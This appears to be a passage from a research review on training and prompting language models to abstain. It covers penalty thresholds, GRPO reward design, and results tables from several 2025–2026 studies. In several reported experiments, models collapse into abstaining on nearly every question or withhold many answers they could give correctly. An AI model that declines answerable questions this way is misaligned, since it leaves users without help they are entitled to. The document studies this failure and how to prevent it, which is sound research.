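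None of the three models acted on the payoffs as announced. A model that answered only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right would get more than 70% of its answers right, and none of them did. In a separate test without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which moves the threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed (41.8% before, 42.5% after). When they instead raised the abstention reward from 0.4 to 40, that share fell to 28.5%. But abstaining was then worth 40 times as much as a correct answer, so the model should have abstained every time, and it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

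### Whether models act on a stated penalty

Leaving the decision to the user can mean that the user applies a threshold to the confidence the model reports, or that the user tells the model how serious an error would be and lets it decide whether to answer. The second approach is more convenient, but it works only if the model responds to what the user tells it.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, would abstain when wrong answers were penalised. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked the model to maximise its expected reward. A control prompt offered "I don't know" without mentioning points. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 responses, although 6% to 36%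 of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 6% of answers wrong loses about 5 points per question on average, whereas always abstaining would score 0.

The models also almost never abstained on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. This is less of a fault at low penalties, because they were right on 85% to 96% of those problems, well above the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 25 the threshold is 96%, and answering nearly everything is clearly a mistake. At a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 once described a problem about salaries as ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply and gave that reply, but then gave a wrong answer as well.

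The exception was GPQA, the hardest of the three sets, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 2% to 11%. Both rates are still far too low for a threshold of 99%, since no model's accuracy on GPQA was above about 74%.

In the open-rubric experiment, by contrast, Kalai and colleagues found that four models abstained more often on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose, though still too rarely. The two studies differed in several ways.

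One explanation for why models abstain more on some benchmarks than on others is that the questions differ. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model may find it easier to notice that it can't recall a name than that it has made a mistake in a calculation. The results on GPQA also suggest that models abstain more when questions are hard. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some models got over a third of MedQA wrong and never abstained.

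Kalai and colleagues also used newer models (GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) than Mohamadi and colleagues (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Newer models may simply be better at this, and even the newer pair is now about a year old.

The wording also differed. The open rubric stated the threshold, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues stated only the points and left the model to work out the threshold. The I-CALM result suggests that this matters. GPT-5 mini did not respond to a hundredfold increase in the penalty when the prompt gave only the points, even though it is from the newer generation and PopQA, like SimpleQA, tests obscure facts. Direct comparisons show a smaller effect. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models the same questions at a threshold of 75%, and they abstained on 20% with the open rubric's usual wording and 24% with the rule stated as point penalties. Kalai and colleagues also saw similar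 performance in a small test with error penalties.

Moon's models abstained more because of an instruction about how to reply. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the open rubric raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than a percentage point. Someone who tested only one threshold might have concluded that the models had become properly cautious.

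Moon also ran a test that didn't require models to judge how likely they were to be right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it under a certain threshold. The small models still barely took the threshold into account. Two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, but their abstentions on real questions hardly changed with the threshold.

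### Putting the threshold in a program

A program can compare two numbers without any of these problems. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes", and corrected that probability using questions with known answers. A program then gave the answer only if the corrected probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, as it should. At 50%, this method scored clearly better than the prompt with the extra line, which led the models to answer only 7% of questions.

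The correction is the weak point. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, which has easier questions, and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the system answered too often and scored worse than abstaining on everything. To fit the correction, a user would need questions of their own with known answers. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, 200 questions were enough to beat constant abstention at that threshold, but 100 were too few. The method also needs an extra query for every answer.

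### Training a model to read the penalty

Since prompting works unreliably, a developer might train the model to respond to a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition problems from the MATH dataset. For each problem, they picked a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random, put it in the prompt and scored the response accordingly. The model abstained more as the penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest. Across separate models, each trained with one fixed penalty, the abstention rate varied by 34 points.

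They suggest that the model learned to treat the penalties partly as noise. A model that ignores the penalty stated in the prompt gets, on average, the same reward as it would with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five values. It can do fairly well this way, and reading the penalty increases its reward only once it has learned to behave differently at each level. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on varying penalties.

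Moon had similar trouble when training OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not used in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. Training on four thresholds corrected this. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions of the model answer over 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

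### Stated confidence against a fixed penalty

If stated confidence were perfectly calibrated, one RLCR model with an adjustable threshold could replace a set of models trained with different fixed penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with an RLCR-style reward and had a program withhold its answer whenever its stated confidence was below L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. At each penalty, they compared this model on MATH with one trained using that penalty.

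| Penalty L | Threshold | RLCR: correct | RLCR: wrong | Fixed penalty: correct | Fixed penalty: wrong | Advantage of fixed penalty, points per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 88.5% | 11.4% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 18.6 |

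The two approaches perform nearly equally when the penalty for errors is low, but the fixed-penalty model performs much better at a penalty of 10. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning confidence that is accurate for every purpose, whereas a fixed-penalty model only has to learn one decision.

Part of the gap in the table comes from stated confidence that is slightly too low. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% removed 38.2 correct answers and 3.2 wrong ones per 100 problems. About 92% of the removed answers were right, just above the 91% threshold, so the program should have kept them. Keeping them would have gained about 6 of the 18.6 points at a penalty of 10. At a penalty of 2, the same calculation accounts for about 3 of the 4.4 points, because answers with a stated confidence between 50% and 67% were right about 80% of the time. A correction like Moon's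 might recover these losses without retraining. The other 12 or so points at a penalty of 10 would remain, because correcting the stated confidence doesn't help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

A developer who knows that errors will be very harmful has a reason to train the model with a heavy penalty for them. A developer whose many users have different needs would have to train and run a separate model for each penalty, and might reasonably accept a somewhat lower score from a single model whose confidence threshold for answering anyone can change.

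## Whether rewarded abstention becomes selective or spreads to everything

Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers and two abstentions. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, the group mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73. Now suppose the developer penalises abstentions almost as heavily as errors, scoring them −0.9. Each abstention still gets +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between scores (see the first section).

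In a group with no correct answer, a penalty for abstaining therefore changes nothing unless it equals the penalty for an error. It does have an effect when the group contains a correct answer. With one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +0.71 if it scores 0 and −0.27 if it scores −0.9.

This distorts the confidence threshold. Scoring an abstention at −0.9 should make abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%. But averaged over groups with six attempts and two abstentions, GRPO encourages abstaining whenever that chance is below about 23%, because the groups with no correct answer reinforce abstaining so strongly.

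A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention then gets an advantage of 0.75 if it scores 0 but only 0.075 if it scores −0.9, so the penalty reduces how strongly training reinforces abstention, as intended.

The division causes the opposite problem when answers are rare, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If seven of eight responses abstain, the remaining answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the error penalty is 1 or 9. Training then encourages any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developer intended a 90% threshold.

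### Ternary rewards on factual questions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared binary and ternary rewards using GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. Their binary reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while the ternary reward gave 0 for an abstention. They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The Llama model's results on CRAG were:

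| Training | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Binary reward | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Ternary, abstention scores −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| Ternary, abstention scores 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| Ternary, abstention scores 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

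The last column shows what Wei and colleagues call truthfulness. The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. Even a score of −0.5 for abstaining led to twice the untrained model's abstention rate, because a wrong answer scored −1.

The ternary model's abstentions were clearly selective. It gave 3.7 points fewer correct answers than the binary-trained model and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. If the binary model had abstained on a random 24% of questions, it would have lost about 14 points of correct answers and avoided 9 points of wrong ones. On the hardest questions, which hardly any method answered correctly, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all of them.

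Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and only 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the answers that disappeared were correct. This isn't necessarily a fault, because at a threshold of 75%, a model should withhold answers that have a 63% chance of being right.

Wei and colleagues argue that abstention becomes selective because training on groups with only wrong answers and abstentions encourages abstaining, while training on groups with abstentions and at least one correct answer discourages it. The second claim is too broad, because with scores of 1, 0 and −1, an abstention gets a negative advantage only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In the earlier group with one correct answer and five wrong ones, an abstention still got +0.71.

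Wei and colleagues used a language model to judge answers in their main experiments. When they used a simple rule-based grader instead, the model trained with the same reward abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A rule that looks for particular wording can reject correct answers phrased differently, so it probably made every answer in many groups look wrong. A developer whose model abstains on everything should check the grader before changing the abstention reward.

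### Whether training improves the choice of questions

A model can improve its selective accuracy by abstaining on the right questions or by answering the rest better. To separate these effects, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared TruthRL-trained models with a program that withheld the original model's least confident answers. They set the program's threshold so that both answered the same share of questions.

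Across nine combinations of model and question set, about 84% of the questions on which the TruthRL models abstained were ones that the original model had answered wrongly. The program's figure was 59% when it measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens, and 85% when it used semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The TruthRL models still made fewer errors, because they corrected more of the original model's answers than they spoiled. The difference was about 5% of the questions they answered.

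Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone, with no credit for abstaining, and used a probe on the hidden states to choose which answers to withhold. At equal coverage, these models had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average than the TruthRL models, and a lower rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. The difference is small, but it weakens the case for rewarding abstention during training. Developers can build a system that abstains without that reward if they use something other than the model, such as a probe, to select which answers to withhold.

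That arrangement also leaves the threshold adjustable. Coverage barely changed when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL models with other abstention rewards. But in Wei and colleagues' own results, abstention rose from 15% to 34%, so the reward's effect on coverage may depend on the model and the data.

### Larger penalties for wrong answers

All of these experiments kept the error penalty at 1. Mohamadi and colleagues varied it in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty from 0 to 20 on logic puzzles about characters who either always tell the truth or always lie. They used Dr. GRPO, which does not scale down larger penalties.

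The model trained with no penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, the model got 77.5% right, abstained on 19.5% and got 3% wrong, losing roughly 7 points of correct answers but avoiding about 12 points of errors. Across the penalties that didn't lead to collapse, the models abstained selectively, on about 5–15% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

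At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. Its abstention rate on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. The model could recover on the easy puzzles because it still attempted some of them and could learn from those attempts. With eight responses per puzzle, a 97% abstention rate leaves at least one attempt in about 22% of groups. At 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups would contain an attempt.

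At a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything and didn't recover. If seven responses abstain and one answers, Dr. GRPO gives the answer an advantage of +0.875 if it is right and −17.5 if it is wrong, so the model needs 20 correct answers to make up for one error. This matches the intended accuracy threshold of 95%, but early in training the model was far below it. About 90% of its responses to hard puzzles initially hit the token limit, and the scoring penalised those too.

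This was a training failure rather than a sensible response to a harsh penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues deducted 20 points per error, the model trained at a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while the model trained at 20 scored zero.

The larger Qwen3.5-4B, whose MATH results appear in the previous section, didn't abstain on everything at any penalty up to 10. Its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34.39%. With a penalty of 1, the model lost 0.9 points of correct answers and avoided 5.2 points of wrong ones. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lost another 19 points of correct answers and avoided only 2.5 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

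Multiple-choice medical questions from the MedMCQA dataset were much harder for Qwen3-1.7B. Without a penalty, it got 50% right. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on 46% of questions and its correct answers fell to 32%. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% of questions but got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of questions.

The medical models' frequent abstention in that last result may be close to the best available policy, even though it looks like collapse. At a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 91%. None of the models reached that accuracy, even on the few questions they chose to answer. To tell collapse from justified caution, a developer has to know whether the model could have identified some questions it would answer accurately enough.

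### Changing the score for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the error penalty at 1 and varied the abstention reward. They trained two small models with GRPO on MedMCQA. Without the option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen3-4B got 67.5%.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
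|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the reward for abstaining rose by a quarter of a point, while Qwen's rate rose gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but Granite's jump is too large to be chance.

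The change also raised Granite's threshold from 37.5% to 50%, moving it above the model's average accuracy of 47%. With that accuracy, answering everything scores better than always abstaining at the lower threshold, but worse at the higher one. Qwen's average accuracy was above all four thresholds.

Granite trained with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining abstained on every question, which earned it 30 points per 100 questions. The Granite model trained with a reward of 0 still answered about a fifth of the questions and would have earned 32.4 points under the same scoring. Because the scores are so close, a developer watching only the average reward could easily miss that the model had stopped answering.

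Open questions caused a different problem because Granite almost never abstained on them, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model writes. Before training, Granite chose "I don't know" on MATH only 0.03% of the time, so only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would have contained an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. The multiple-choice questions listed abstaining as an option, and Granite chose it 6.6% of the time before training.

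Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first giving the model supervised training on example responses. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model got 35% of the MATH problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They describe this as halving the untrained model's errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy. But a model given reinforcement learning without the supervised stage got 66% right and 34% wrong, so adding that stage reduced correct answers by 31 points and errors by 8.

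In the other version, Jha and colleagues followed a method called R-Tuning, substituting "I don't know" for the answers to questions that the model had got wrong. This did worse on MATH than replacing answers at random, with 21% right and 34% wrong. They blame the large number of "I don't know" examples. After the supervised stage, the model responded "I don't know" about 60% of the time.

Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning, a supervised method, to train Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's factual questions. The model then abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Supervised training seems to have taught the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, while reinforcement learning on its own successes and failures mostly limited abstention to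 questions it found hard.

### How abstention spreads from hard questions to easy ones

A developer might expect a model to learn separately about each question, abstaining on the hard ones and still answering the easy ones. Che and colleagues explain why this can fail. Let P be the probability that the model answers rather than abstains, and let v be the internal value that determines P, so that a higher v makes answering more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, based on a measure called KL divergence, which should keep v near its starting value v₀. In the simplest case, where each question has its own v, training changes v in proportion to

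P(1 − P) × [p(1 + L) − L − β(v − v₀)]

where p is the chance that an answer would be right, L is the error penalty and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. The first part of the bracket, p(1 + L) − L, is the average score for answering. It pushes v up when p is above the confidence threshold and down when p is below it. The last part pulls v back towards v₀.

The factor P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers, scales the effect of both the reward that could bring the model back to answering and the penalty meant to keep it near its starting point. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so both effects weaken as the model stops answering.

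A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so lowering v on hard questions can also lower it on easy ones. Che and colleagues show that this can lead to general abstention when answering everything would lose points on average. If every question had its own v, abstention wouldn't spread this way, because v would rise for questions above the threshold and fall only for those below it.

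The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. The model had to begin each response with a token that committed it to answering or refusing. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 on 500 easy questions that it hadn't seen in training. It still knew the answers to most of them, because it got 94–97% right when forced to answer.

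When the reward signal was removed from only the hard questions in a control run, the median stayed at nearly 1. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse on the easy ones. The collapse occurred even though the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so Dr. GRPO, which removes that division, would not fully prevent it.

One run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but began to recover after more than 6,000 steps, and the model eventually answered most of the easy questions again. Mohamadi and colleagues trained for at most 312 steps and Jha and colleagues for at most 500, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the collapses would have been permanent.

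Che and colleagues' remedy is to keep abstention out of training. The model is trained with a reward much like RLCR's to answer every question and state its confidence, and a program then withholds answers whose confidence falls below the threshold. On the same mixture of questions, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers designed the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, so it tests the mechanism but doesn't show how often collapse happens in practice.

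### Giving credit later in training

A developer could perhaps give "I don't know" no credit while the model is still improving and introduce credit afterwards, a possibility the earlier case for no credit left open. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google.

To find the cause of early collapse, they first sampled eight responses to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the groups of responses that could teach a model about abstaining. Most of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such groups, as in the example at the start of this section, any credit for abstaining strongly pushes the model towards it. With a fixed ternary reward and 64 questions per training step, Llama soon abstained on every question. All responses in a group then scored the same, so learning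 stopped.

KARL scores abstentions according to whether any of the eight responses in a group is correct. If none is, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. If at least one is, an abstention loses 1, just like a wrong answer. The generous reward in groups with no correct response makes no difference under GRPO, because an abstention's advantage there depends only on how many responses abstain. The penalty in the other groups does make a difference. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of −0.38 instead of +0.71.

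Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward and half use KARL's reward. In the second, all of them use KARL's reward. Gao and colleagues also tried other schedules with Llama:

| Schedule | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward throughout | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Fixed ternary reward throughout | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
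| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 22.0 |
| Binary first, then KARL's reward | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% | 11.0 |
| Half binary first, then KARL's reward | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Half binary throughout | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 19.2 |

Withholding all credit for abstention in the first stage failed completely. By the time abstentions could earn points, the model no longer produced any, so there was nothing to reinforce. The mixed first stage worked because accuracy improved while the model still abstained sometimes. A developer who delays the credit therefore has to make sure the model still says "I don't know" occasionally.

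KARL's advantage over the fixed reward depends on how much errors matter. With Llama, KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more correct answers than the fixed reward and 5.2 points more wrong ones. With Qwen, it gave 14.4 points more correct answers but 19.1 points more wrong ones, so it did worse than the fixed reward if each wrong answer cancels out a correct one. Gao and colleagues rank KARL higher with both models, using a reliability score that also penalises answering too few questions.

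Abstention also spread less to other tasks with KARL. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the fixed reward raised Llama's abstention rate from 2% to 28% and lowered its accuracy from 64% to 53%, although the training contained only factual questions. With KARL, the model abstained on 11% of the questions and its accuracy was 62.5%.

### Adjusting the push question by question

*TIAR* also uses the group's results, but in nearly the opposite way. Its abstention reward, described in the first section, is 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. *TIAR* reports that putting this reward directly into GRPO raised the group mean on hard questions, which weakened the signal from the rare correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

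*TIAR*'s final version calculates the advantages with the ordinary ternary reward, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to those of the abstentions only. In the group with one correct answer and five wrong ones, p̂ is 1/6, so each abstention's advantage rises from +0.71 to +1.37. KARL would give each abstention −0.38 because it treats one success in six attempts as a sign that the model knows the answer, while *TIAR* treats it as luck. KARL's interpretation is more useful on a problem the model is still learning to solve, and *TIAR*'s is more useful when the question asks for an obscure date.

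The measured benefit of *TIAR* is small. The paper trains Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tests them on AbstentionBench, which covers questions with false premises, missing context and unknown answers. It reports that its method beat the fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, using a measure that combines how many unanswerable questions the model declines with how often its abstentions are justified. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this good would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The results also come from single training runs.

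*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use a search engine, gives each question its own abstention reward, with a higher reward when the model is less likely to succeed. If the model abstains more than expected across a batch, the reward falls for every question in the batch, and if it abstains too little, the reward rises. This might stop a collapse into total abstention before it is complete. But the method uses GRPO, so in a group of only failures and abstentions, lowering the abstention reward has no effect until it falls to the score for a wrong answer.

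### Average accuracy and the threshold

Much of the variation between these experiments follows from how the threshold compares with the model's average accuracy. The table below lists both. For the MATH problems and for Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, accuracy is that of a model trained with no error penalty. For the other models, it is the share of answers that were right before training.

| Model and questions | Average accuracy | Threshold | Abstained after training |
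|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 88% | 50% | 6% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA | 47% | 37.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 88% | 83% | 13% |
| Llama 8B, CRAG | 53% | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 67.5% | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 88% | 91% | 34% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA | 47% | 50% | 78% |
| Llama 8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 50% | 83% |
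| Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA | 50% | 67% | 79% |
| Granite 2B, MedMCQA | 47% | 65% | 100% |

The models abstained on a minority of questions when their average accuracy was clearly above the threshold, and on most questions when it was well below. Che and colleagues identify this condition, and it may also explain why, with the same model and ternary reward, Wei and colleagues avoided collapse on CRAG while Gao and colleagues ran into it on Natural Questions.

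Some of this pattern is correct behaviour, since a weaker model should abstain more often. But a developer can check before training whether answering every training question would score worse than always abstaining. If it would, starting with a lower threshold or easier questions is safer.

Training questions can also be too easy. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions that it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. With KARL, training on questions with a success rate of about 10% worked nearly as well as training on the standard mixture, which had a success rate of around 40%. A model needs to fail on some questions to learn when to abstain, but if it fails on too many, a fixed reward is more likely than KARL's to teach it to abstain indiscriminately.

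### How many correct answers a model gives up

Models lose some correct answers even when they abstain selectively. The next table compares models that earned credit for abstaining with models that were trained on similar questions but almost never abstained. The last column shows how many correct answers were lost for each error avoided. If an abstention is worth nothing, abstaining is worthwhile when the harm from one error exceeds the benefit of that many correct answers.

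| Model, questions and training | Correct: before → after | Wrong: before → after | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH, penalty of 1 | 88.5% → 87.6% | 11.4% → 6.3% | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, average of four factual tests, ternary reward | 52.2% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 18.8% | 0.27 |
| Llama 8B, Natural Questions, KARL | 56.3% → 42.7% | 43.7% → 16.7% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MedMCQA, penalty of 1 | 50.1% → 31.9% | 49.9% → 21.9% | 0.65 |
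| Llama 8B, Natural Questions, fixed ternary reward | 56.3% → 34.9% | 43.7% → 11.5% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH, penalty of 10 | 88.5% → 62.9% | 11.4% → 2.8% | 2.9 |
| Granite 2B, MATH, random "I don't know" examples first | 66% → 35% | 34% → 26% | 3.9 |

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, every trade in the table is worthwhile except the last two. Even a worthwhile trade may not suit a user, though. On Natural Questions, the fixed reward made Llama withhold more than a third of the correct answers it could have given.

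Almost all of these models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current systems. Jha and colleagues found that the larger of their two models kept more of its correct answers, but it also started with higher accuracy, so the difference may not be due to size. The largest model in any of the experiments is Llama 3.3 70B, which Wei and colleagues trained with the ternary reward. Averaged over four factual tests, its wrong answers fell from the original model's 28.6% to 21.0%, while its correct answers stayed at about 51%. Wei and colleagues don't report results for a 70-billion-parameter model trained with a binary reward, which might have given more correct answers.

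## How many tokens models spend before they abstain

When a model abstains, most of the compute goes to the reasoning before it. In models not specifically trained to abstain, the amount of reasoning depends on the model and on why it can't answer.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made mathematics problems unsolvable and counted the tokens in models' responses. Their largest set contains 582 school problems from GSM8K, each with one number removed. A problem about how far someone runs in a week might leave out the length of each sprint, for example. The table compares responses to these questions with responses to the originals:

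| Model | Trained to reason at length | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number removed | Abstained, number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Models without reasoning training wrote no more about the defective questions than about the complete ones. The reasoning models mostly wrote two to four times as much about the defective questions as about the complete ones, and all except o1 abstained less often than GPT-4o.

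These averages include responses that ended in an invented answer, so they don't show how many tokens an abstention takes. An easier set of problems gives a closer estimate. Fan and colleagues made it by attaching the question from one school problem to the story from another, so that a story about cookies might end with a question about pencils. GPT-4o abstained on 96% of these and averaged 122 tokens, while o1 abstained on 99% and averaged 581. Nearly all of those responses were abstentions, so o1 used almost five times as many tokens per abstention as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84% and averaged 1,996 tokens.

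The reasoning models usually expressed doubt early on that the question could be solved. Fan and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs and had GPT-4o check each one for such doubt. On the GSM8K questions with a number removed, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of its responses. The doubt first appeared around the second paragraph on average, while the responses averaged 54 paragraphs. In the remaining paragraphs, the model went back over the question, considered what the user might have meant and tried out assumptions. It used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response, compared with about 4 times on complete questions.

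A model can easily learn this habit from another model's responses. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had no previous reasoning training, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. Qwen's responses to school problems became much longer, especially when a number was missing, and it abstained less often.

### Smaller gaps in later models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons on other open models in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, as did Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. In the table, the mixed questions come from Gu and colleagues and cover mathematics, science, history and medicine. The school and competition problems come from Liu and colleagues.

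| Model | Questions | Tokens, answerable | Tokens, unanswerable | Ratio | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Mixed | 1,687 | 2,606 | 1.5 | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Mixed | 2,659 | 2,839 | 1.1 | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | School | 597 | 1,935 | 3.2 | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Competition | 3,169 | 4,878 | 1.5 | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | School | 877 | 1,279 | 1.5 | 82% |
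| Qwen3-14B | Competition | 3,768 | 3,713 | 1.0 | 54% |

The Qwen3 models used at most about 50% more tokens on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and on competition problems Qwen3-14B used no more. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) also found a modest gap, with averages of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones.

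A model with a smaller ratio can still use many tokens when it abstains. Qwen3-14B's ratio is near 1 on competition problems because it writes almost 3,800 tokens even when the question has an answer. Liu and colleagues also cut off every response at 10,000 tokens, which hides the length of the longest failures.

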